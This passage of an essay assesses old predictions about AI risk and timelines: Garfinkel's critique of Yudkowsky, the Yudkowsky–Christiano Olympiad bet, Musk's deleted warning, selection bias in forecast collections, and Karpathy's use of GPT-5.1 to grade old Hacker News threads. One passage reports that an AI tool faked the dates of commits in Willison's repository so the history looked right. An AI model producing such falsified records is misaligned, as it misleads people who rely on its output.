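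Two people said what would test their views. Soares didn't expect next-generation models trained only on data from before 1990 to come up with the indirect methods of stating human values that researchers have proposed since then. He admitted that this test was only tangentially related to the ability he cared about. Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's view of the problem, thought that current models do care about our preferences, and that the question was whether powerful ones would do so robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into misbehaving, without adding separate filters.

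### Garfinkel's list of failures

Sixteen months before Barnett's post, Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used Yudkowsky's old predictions to argue that people should stop giving Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. Yudkowsky had just written that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best die with dignity. Garfinkel, who also works on AI risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage. He thought even a risk that small deserved extremely serious attention, but he worried that newcomers were frightening themselves by deferring to Yudkowsky.

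Garfinkel considered two of his examples fairly clear failures. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 his institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". A defender of Yudkowsky quoted the next sentence, which Garfinkel hadn't, where the institute called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. That caveat makes the forecast less arrogant, though it was still badly wrong.

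Another example comes from the debate with Hanson. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But the exchange in Garfinkel's own footnote shows that Hanson had raised the number. Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after an AI had nanotechnology, and that some years of work would come before that. Garfinkel's point that ten orders of magnitude with a delay would be just as extreme is fair, but a reader who skips the footnote gets the wrong idea of what Yudkowsky said.

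The remaining examples are arguments that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had trusted too much. They are harder to score because many researchers, including the defender, still accept them.

Garfinkel described his own examples as cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The defender still objected, saying he could write a more damaging list about any leading figure in effective altruism, the movement most of these readers belonged to. He also noted that Yudkowsky tells visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Another reader replied that disavowing a forecast doesn't remove it from one's record.

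That reply is right, but so is the complaint about selection. Someone who is wrong about a tenth of their predictions can supply half a dozen embarrassing ones, and so can someone who is wrong about nine-tenths. Garfinkel's list also contains only errors in one direction, towards faster progress, more danger or more certainty about either. Yudkowsky has underestimated AI as well, since he bet against AlphaGo in 2016 and failed to foresee GPT-3. He also wrongly predicted, in a bet on LessWrong's register, that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson. These errors don't improve his record as a forecaster, but they suggest that his problem is overconfidence more than a habit of expecting things too soon.

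Garfinkel also wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Readers found an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015. Yudkowsky's excuse was that almost nobody put probability distributions on forecasts then, because he hadn't yet told them to.

He was at least half joking, but someone checked the dates and found that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, long before Yudkowsky's best-known essays. The defender, who had credited Yudkowsky with creating the community's habit of forecasting, then gave him somewhat less credit.

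Richard Ngo objected on different grounds, arguing that people who break new ground will have mixed records and that those with clean records have mostly never made a big claim. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but saw this as a reason to read him, not to adopt his probabilities. The probabilities matter for some decisions. One commenter calculated that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a human-made plague that would end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%.

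Garfinkel had warned that there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something in the post. He soon published a list of four things he would change:

- He would either defend his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or drop it, since the examples didn't do enough to support it.
- He would explain how he had found the examples.
- He would make clear that his complaint about sudden takeoffs was that nobody had good enough arguments in the 2000s to be very confident of one.
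- He would add caveats to an example about the mathematics of consistent choice, or remove it, because two readers had shown him a more charitable interpretation.

His account of how he found the examples is the most useful item. Some years before writing the post, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. For the post, he used the first examples that came to mind. He had meant to present each as the main belief of its stage, but realised he couldn't defend this and called them cherry-picked instead. By his own account, then, he had formed his conclusion before he chose the examples.

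Garfinkel stood by the rest, including the nanotechnology example. The defender had compared it to a silly school essay, and he answered that very few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it.

### How long AI would be useful first

In 2025 LessWrong readers argued over a familiar picture from writing on AI risk, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together on a very long scale of intelligence. The picture implies that AI should pass both at almost the same time, so there should not be many years of useful but limited AI. Several readers thought it had aged badly. One disagreed, saying that language models could barely reason until December 2024 and that two systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad eight months later. This reader argued that the picture would have aged very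 well if AI surpassed everyone within another couple of years.

Others replied by citing older texts. Yudkowsky had defined "fast" in 2008 as weeks or hours. Soon after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander had illustrated what Bostrom and others feared with the example of an AI that goes from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to having proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and no AI has made a leap like that.

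A former MIRI employee recalled understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from nearly useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee thought that many of the group's other predictions made sense only on that reading, and that everyone should have been clearer.

The old texts support this recollection on speed but are vaguer about the starting point. The closest match is a passage that Garfinkel quotes from the book of the Hanson debate, in which Yudkowsky describes "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a team much like those of the time has a few new insights, goes down to the basement and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Nothing in the passage suggests that the world has had years of useful AI by then. But in December 2008 Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might smoothly improve a limited mind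 as far as average human ability, and said that this would count against him to some degree if it happened.

He evidently thought a long useful period was unlikely, but he didn't rule it out. Anyone who now says "fast" could always have meant several years is mistaken about what he wrote. The years of useful chatbots don't refute his separate claim about what happens once an AI can improve itself.

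People also disagree about whether this weakens the case for worrying about AI. Garfinkel said that the classic presentations usually began by arguing for a sudden takeoff and based the rest of their argument on it. Yudkowsky's defender couldn't remember any that made it a necessary premise, and thought the danger was much the same whether the change took a week or four years. Both may be right, since authors often begin with a premise that their conclusion doesn't depend on.

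In another thread, someone complained that Yudkowsky should not mock other people's clear forecasts of when AI would arrive when he had published none of his own. A defender quoted him as saying that naming particular years was "cognitively harmful" but that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". The defender took this to mean 2045 at the latest and probably nearer 2040. Yudkowsky's statement is a real prediction but a loose one, because AI arriving in 2030 or 2048 would count little against it.

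Even careful people misreported old claims in these arguments. One writer wrote that Christiano had listed Yudkowsky's belief in a small team building superintelligence as a failed prediction. A reader found that Christiano had used the word "incorrectly" only about the Higgs boson. The writer then corrected the sentence to say that Christiano had offered the belief as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment.

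### What Yudkowsky's critics had predicted

One reader who reread the 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano thought Christiano now looked mildly better. He had expected AI to attract more investment, earn more revenue and have larger effects before it reached human level, and coding ability to improve more smoothly. The reader also thought Christiano had been wrong about the chip maker Nvidia.

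The part about investment has held up very well, with five American technology companies on course to invest over $800 billion in 2026, but Christiano wrote it in 2021, a year after GPT-3. His 2018 essay set its test in terms of world output, and growth in output has not yet sped up. The essay supports the claim that gradualists expected useful AI to arrive before overwhelming AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they foresaw large AI revenues. Any claim that they foresaw those revenues before 2020 should be backed by a figure from before 2020.

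In early 2022 the two men tried to say where they differed, in the comments under Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky named three things that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own:

- Ordinary skilled programmers will earn $10 million a year.
- The world economy will double within some four-year period before the world ends.
- Somebody will spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

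Christiano was happy to bet on the economy. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after the alignment danger had peaked. Yudkowsky had misjudged Christiano's views on two of the three, even after months of discussion and with Christiano there to correct him. People who reconstruct an opponent's views from memory a decade later presumably do worse.

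Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't manage to bet on economic growth either. Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end, so Christiano suggested paying him as soon as it seemed there wasn't time for four more years of progress, for instance if the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying.

He also assumed that he gave a much higher probability than Yudkowsky to somebody spending $1 billion on training a model. Neither stated a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts.

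Hanson is the academic optimist who has gained most from later retelling. Garfinkel was too generous in thinking that Hanson's side of the 2008 debate fitted the following years better because Hanson had stressed computing power and "content", which Garfinkel explained as meaning data. Hanson's main example of content was Cyc, whose facts were entered by hand, and he had dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence. Garfinkel did say in a footnote that Cyc now looks like a dead end, and in the main text that Hanson wasn't imagining anything like deep learning. But readers who remember only that Hanson was right about data will credit him with close to the opposite of what he wrote.

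### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question to bet on, in November 2021. It was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on it, said at least 16%.

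They were betting for credit as forecasters. The credit depends on the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour.
- If none did, it would be 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour.

Christiano expressed the ratios as base-2 logarithms, which gave one bit for a gold medal and about an eighth of a bit for no gold medal. A reader who began by trusting the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano only slightly more than Yudkowsky without one.

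Yudkowsky's "at least" could have let him say after a win that he had really meant 40%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit than a factor of two, and invited him to publish a higher figure beforehand so that he would also lose more if he was wrong. After emailing him, Christiano recorded the prediction as 16%, without the "at least".

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold. Willison reproduced the statement on his blog. Google's system also reached gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

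Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier score on the question is 0.71, and Christiano's is 0.85. Traders on Manifold did much better than either of them. Soon after the market opened, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40% and considered this a very good trade. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than both Yudkowsky and Christiano, giving a probability of 2.3%. As far as the two questions match, the result favours Christiano over the superforecasters by about 3.5 to 1, a larger ratio than the one by which it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano.

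Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight may be too much. A reader argued that neither man had thought about the Olympiad for long, so the result is weak evidence about their wider views of AI, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling into a footnote. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving and it had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there was only weak evidence against his belief that progress is smooth where many companies compete.

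Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which hardly anyone in these disputes has done. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These figures imply how far he should have moved the other way if no AI had won. Since his probabilities have to average out to what he believed beforehand, the figure for 2040 would have fallen to

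(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40)/0.92 ≈ 24%,

and the figure for a hard takeoff to about 28%.

He added that he would change his view less if an AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened. OpenAI's model earned full marks on five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest under a rule Christiano had set beforehand. He had given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, and that prediction seems to have held up. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so the result doesn't favor Christiano over him.

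Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better bets. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to find an event within five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano 25%, because he expected surprises but did not know where they would come. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk of his own, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. An undecided reader would need seven independent results like the Olympiad, all in Yudkowsky's favour, to be 99% sure that he was the better forecaster.

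## Whose expectations were recorded, what was lost, and attempts at grading

People can argue about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was the better forecaster because both published so much. Most people with opinions about AI before 2020 published far less, and the optimists' opinions are often harder to find than the pessimists'.

### Who wrote things down

The best-known pessimists wrote at length on a few sites, above all LessWrong, that still have the old posts and most of the comments. Hanson and Brooks, both optimists, did the same on their own blogs, but they were unusual. Researchers at universities and companies were more likely to give talks, answer journalists' questions or write short posts on social media, and hardly anyone has collected these.

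Some of the optimists' statements are easy to find only because someone interested in AI risk asked for them or copied them. Pat Hayes called the idea of extinction "ludicrous" when Kruel emailed him. Fan (2015) interviewed the new organisation OpenAI for SingularityHUB, and the Future of Life Institute reposted the piece, *Inside OpenAI*. Fan thought a billion dollars in initial funding had freed OpenAI from needing to make money. Someone else chose the questions in both cases, so we learn less about what the optimists would have raised themselves.

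People misremember even the opinions that survive. In a later LessWrong discussion, someone recalled a set of old interviews, evidently Kruel's, in which only one AI expert had expected AI in our lifetimes and a dozen others had called it unknowable or impossible. But half of those who gave Kruel a full set of dates gave a 50% chance of AI by 2035 or earlier. The same person praised the AI researcher Jan Leike for forecasting, decades in advance, that AI would arrive by about 2030. Another participant agreed that Leike had been among the most correct, before the first realised they had meant Shane Legg.

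Many pessimists left no record either. When LessWrong members argued about who had seen powerful AI coming a decade earlier, one listed themselves along with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Gwern. A reader could find no posts by that member from the time, and the member withdrew the claim, explaining that they had been convinced by then but had only told people around them. Another member's account may well be true, but nobody can check it. They recalled giving a 20% chance in 2016 to reaching AGI just by scaling up deep learning, and said that academic colleagues had frowned on even that much.

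This imbalance makes it easy to compare the two camps unfairly. A pessimist's record may contain twenty years of arguments, asides and jokes, while an optimist's may consist of three sentences that a journalist chose to quote. Whoever wrote more will have more hits and more misses, so the pessimists will look foolish if someone compares each camp's worst lines and prescient if someone compares the best.

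### How collections of predictions go wrong

AI Impacts argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that this kind of selection skews collections of AI timelines toward early dates. Its reasoning is that people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public, because they are more worried about it and have something surprising to report. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so someone who collects predictions from the books will miss the later ones.

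Collectors can also introduce the bias. MIRI's dataset of AI predictions originally included Kurzweil's side of the Turing test bet but not Kapor's. It also drew on a group of people who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, but it included only the first answer, recorded as a prediction of 70 years.

Surveys should suffer less from this because people answer them when asked. AI Impacts found that the median predicted date for human-level AI was earlier in public statements than in surveys, but by less than a decade.

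AI Impacts thought the choice of experts mattered more. According to its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, where "optimistic" means expecting AI soon, 29 of the 41 statements in the dataset since 2000 came from AI researchers, and 13 of those 29 came from people working specifically on AGI. The AGI group's median predicted date was about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so AI Impacts suspected that selection bias explained most of the gap, though it granted that the AGI researchers might know more.

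After the progress of the past few years, the early dates look better than the late ones. Adding a couple of decades to correct for the bias would probably have made the forecasts worse. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists selection bias and incentives to hype among the weaknesses of AI company leaders as forecasters, but also says they have been "most right recently".

A different problem with collections of failed predictions is that they make forecasters look hastier than they were, because the dates in many longer-range predictions haven't passed yet. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with an imaginary example. Here is a similar one. In each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. At the end of 2010 there is still no AI, so six of the nine groups are wrong: three that said 10 years,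 two that said 20 and one that said 30. Ten-year predictions are half of the failures, although they were only a third of all the predictions.

The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI's progress, and warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. Surveys can reach people who don't make such predictions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents. But no survey can now recover what researchers thought in 2015 if they didn't record it then.

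### Elon Musk's deleted comment

In November 2014, shortly before Hanson's bets on automation, a comment by Elon Musk appeared on Edge.org, a site where well-known thinkers respond to one another. Responding to a piece about AI by Jaron Lanier, he put "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared, but a Reddit user called Buck-Nasty shared a screenshot, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*.

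LessWrong readers weren't sure the removed Edge comment attributed to Musk was real. One asked whether anybody had seen it on the site, since a picture is easy to fake. Another guessed that a crank had emailed Edge in Musk's name, and found "10 years at most" too overconfident and inarticulate for Musk. Someone else thought impersonation was the most plausible explanation for the removal. A reader who accepted the comment as real suggested that Musk might have deleted it because he felt he had gone too far.

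Musk's spokespeople then confirmed that he had written the comment. He had meant it as an email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, not for publication, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. This accounts for the clumsy style and the deletion without assuming that the comment was fake or that he had changed his mind. If anything, the private setting makes the comment better evidence of what he believed, because he wasn't trying to impress the public.

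News outlets quoted Musk's words differently. In SlashGear's version he writes about progress in "artificial general intelligence", but in IBTimes UK's it is only "artificial intelligence". In SlashGear's version and in TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years*, he also calls himself "normally super pro technology". IBTimes UK left that sentence out of its quotation without marking the gap. Bednar, relying on reports by two other outlets, wrote for redOrbit that Musk had predicted "a negative event" within the next decade. This overstated Musk's claim, because he had written about a risk.

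Musk's ten years ended in November 2024 without a disaster that most people would blame on AI, so he was wrong if he was predicting one. His defenders have a better case if he meant that AI would become capable of causing one. His comment is too short to show which he meant.

In the replies on LessWrong, one commenter with a background in AI called Musk a Cassandra and said the remaining hurdles would take much longer than five or ten years. Someone replied that Cassandra was right. Another commenter expected their own team to surpass human performance by 2018 and dismissed the dangers as "highly over-blown", which shows that an optimist could have a very short timeline. Several of this person's replies are preserved but easy to miss, because LessWrong hides comments that enough readers vote down and shows only a name and a negative score.

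### What a date can hide

A web archive's copy of a page is better evidence than a screenshot because an independent organisation made and dated it. The date shows when the archive's software visited the page, so the text existed by then but may be years older. An archive can easily miss a comment that stays up for only a few hours.

Some texts were written in one year and published in another. Irpan wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020) on 12 March 2019, the day after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, but did not share it widely then because the subject was touchy. He published it "with some editing" after Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. There is no reason to doubt his account, but without the draft, readers can't tell which sentences date from 2019.

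An edit history would solve that problem, provided it is genuine. Willison took OpenAI's mission statements from its tax returns for 2016 to 2024 and had an AI tool put them in a repository, a store of files that records every change. The tool faked the dates of the changes to make the history look right. Willison said so openly, and the tax returns are excellent evidence, but someone who found only the repository might trust its dates because they thought the changes were recorded as they happened.

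Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, sometimes changes the displayed times of comments when moderators give an old submission a second chance on the front page. One reader pointed out that a comment written before an event could then appear to have come after it. When another reader raised the issue with jasonthorsness, who had built a tool for replaying old discussions, he or she said the adjustments were temporary.

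Old discussions also get republished elsewhere. Yudkowsky's posts from the 2008 debate moved from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong and then into MIRI's book, which left out other readers' comments. Commenters may also change names, as Unknown did before describing the bet with Yudkowsky again in 2017. Anyone who checks only the newest copy can miss the objection that changed an argument, or not realize that two usernames belong to the same person.

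### Research that MIRI kept private

Some of the pessimists' record is missing because they decided not to publish it. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it specifically decided to release them.

One reason Soares gave was that MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time away from improving them. He compared its work to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were much less useful to others than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. He also worried that an insight into making AI safe might help someone make it more powerful. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because of this worry, and reported that they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed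 not to share anything. Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty attracting staff and donors.

He wrote that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of recent progress in machine learning but disagreed about timelines, and he gave no numbers. GPT-2 appeared three months later. MIRI had therefore chosen to publish less just before language models became important, and people now argue about what it expected from them. The policy covered research results, and MIRI's staff kept giving their opinions in public, but outsiders can't know whether anyone there changed their mind about neural networks in private. It would be unfair for critics to assume that nobody did, or for MIRI to claim credit for foresight it didn't publish.

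Companies keep far more private, and outsiders often learn of it only through lawsuits. Willison reproduces an email that Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, partly to make it harder for new competitors to get funding. A company would be unlikely to state that motive publicly.

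### Karpathy's 930 threads

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI in its early years, was grading the comments in ten-year-old Hacker News threads in his head when he realised that a language model might do it better. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes his program, which downloaded the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015, along with their comments, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking to grade. The 930 threads took about an hour and cost about $58.

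For each thread, the model was prompted to summarise the discussion, find out what had happened since, and choose the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. It then graded individual commenters and scored the thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect.

The announcement of OpenAI, which had 376 comments, got a 10 in *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025). The model wrote that OpenAI's promise to be an open non-profit that shared its patents "now reads almost like an alternate timeline". It also said that OpenAI was now "a capped-profit entity", but OpenAI had replaced that structure earlier in 2025. According to the project's home page, the model had a browser, so it could have checked. A grader that gets the outcome wrong will probably get some of the grades wrong too.

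The interest scores also reintroduce the selection problem. Karpathy collected whole front pages, which is much fairer than picking memorable threads, but he told the model to give high scores to discussions that had become prominent. As a result, someone who starts with the discussions that scored ten will mostly read about things that turned out to matter.

Many of the grades have nothing to do with prediction. *Hall of Fame* (Karpathy, 2025) includes an A for an accurate account of American bombing tactics in the Second World War. One person got a C for submitting an article, although the model's explanation was "no visible prediction". In the Hacker News discussion of the project, Karpathy agreed that the model too readily graded comments that were just good or bad in general. He had also noticed that it recognised well-known usernames and seemed slightly biased by them.

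Other readers checked the grades against the original comments. One found that someone had received a C− for writing that the programming language Swift "could become" a serious competitor to JavaScript, which reads more like a hope than a forecast. Another commenter got an F for doubting that every website needed encryption, although the same comment included an update thanking people for raising points the commenter hadn't considered.

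People have since tried to grade predictions more carefully. *How did Leo do* (2026) used Claude to check the claims in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay on how fast AI would improve, and had Gemini criticise the results twice. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the same essay by what "a careful 2024 reader" would have taken it to mean, rather than by the most defensible reading available later. Its one verdict of "Wrong" is on the essay's claim that freely available models would fade. The scorecard allows that verdict to go back to "Open" if those models fall more than about 18 months behind the best models for two generations in a row.

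The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, and its *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the ten made in 2025. The report never edits the original wording and tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, which is sensible when they make up half of the verdicts. Grading your own forecasts is difficult even when they are recent. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction made that January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster thought AI had clearly proved her wrong, but found the result more ambiguous when she looked more closely.

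### Graders that know what happened

Karpathy wanted the grader to use hindsight, since he was asking who had turned out to be right. But hindsight also affects which sentences look like predictions, how a grader reads an ambiguous one, and how hard the prediction seems to have been. GPT-5.1 was trained on text written long after 2015, so it had all of these problems even without searching the web.

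A prompt can't remove that knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether models told to ignore later events would forecast like models whose training data didn't cover those events. The forecasts differed, and the paper recommends testing models only on events that happened after their training data ends. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't read the outcome.

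Search engines can leak the answer too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that about 1.65% of the search results its system used for old questions contained later information. Removing the suspicious forecasts made little difference to its accuracy, so leaks from searching may be a smaller problem than what the model already knows. *Hindcast* (2026) avoids search leaks by replaying prediction market questions against a frozen archive of Reddit posts, where a model can look up only what was written by a chosen date. This works only for questions that resolve after the model's training, which rules out anything from 2015.

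In principle, someone could train a grader only on old text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on their knowledge of the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained entirely on historical text did best when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, but much worse than commercial models when they had to write their own answers. A model trained on text up to 2015 might therefore help judge how surprising a claim was at the time, but it would probably be bad at explaining an argument.

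### A fairer way to grade

Graders should decide which texts to use before reading them, and publish the rule. They might collect every comment about OpenAI's launch on LessWrong and Hacker News, add recorded talks and interviews by AI researchers from the same month, and randomly draw equal numbers of claims from optimists and pessimists. They would need to classify people as optimists or pessimists by what they said about danger, not by how soon they expected advanced AI. 1a3orn did part of this by grading only what was in one book.

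The sample would have to be large. Suppose 70% of one camp's claims came true and 60% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a grader would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.1² ≈ 350

claims from each camp, and more if many of them depended on the same event. Collecting them is no longer difficult. Willison (2026), in *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, shows how easily anyone can download a user's last thousand comments and give them to a model.

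People who don't know the outcomes should then extract the claims. Nobody who has used a chatbot can do this for claims about language models, but many people don't know who won a StarCraft match in 2018. The people extracting claims should not see usernames or vote counts. They should note any hedges and be free to report that a comment contains no prediction. Removing names may not be enough, since one of Karpathy's readers warned that a model can recognise well-known writers by their style. Giving the graders a reworded claim would be safer, as long as somebody checks that the rewording is fair.

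Language models can help find the predictions in a text if people check their work. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* reports that a model sometimes merged several predictions into one, but also caught a prediction the author had missed, in a sentence containing the word "predict". The list of claims and the rules for resolving them should be final before anyone looks up what happened.

At least two people should grade each claim separately, ideally one from each camp. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If both mark 80% of claims as correct, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 84% of the time, they have achieved only half of the possible improvement on chance:

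(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Two language models are a poor substitute for two independent people, because they were trained on much of the same text and share much of their hindsight. Graders should also compare each claim with what other people expected at the time, using a survey or Metaculus question where available. Otherwise, people who predicted little change will get the best scores.

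Finally, graders should publish everything, including the claims they couldn't resolve, the ones they disagreed about and the ones their own side got wrong. Karpathy's public results pages include the gaps, such as a thread about birth defects in Brazil that has no analysis. A full list would also show how many people in each camp had left nothing to grade.

If grading becomes routine, people may leave fewer records to grade. One of Karpathy's readers worried that ranking commenters by accuracy would push them towards safe and boring opinions. Another was already planning to remove files from cloud storage as a precaution.
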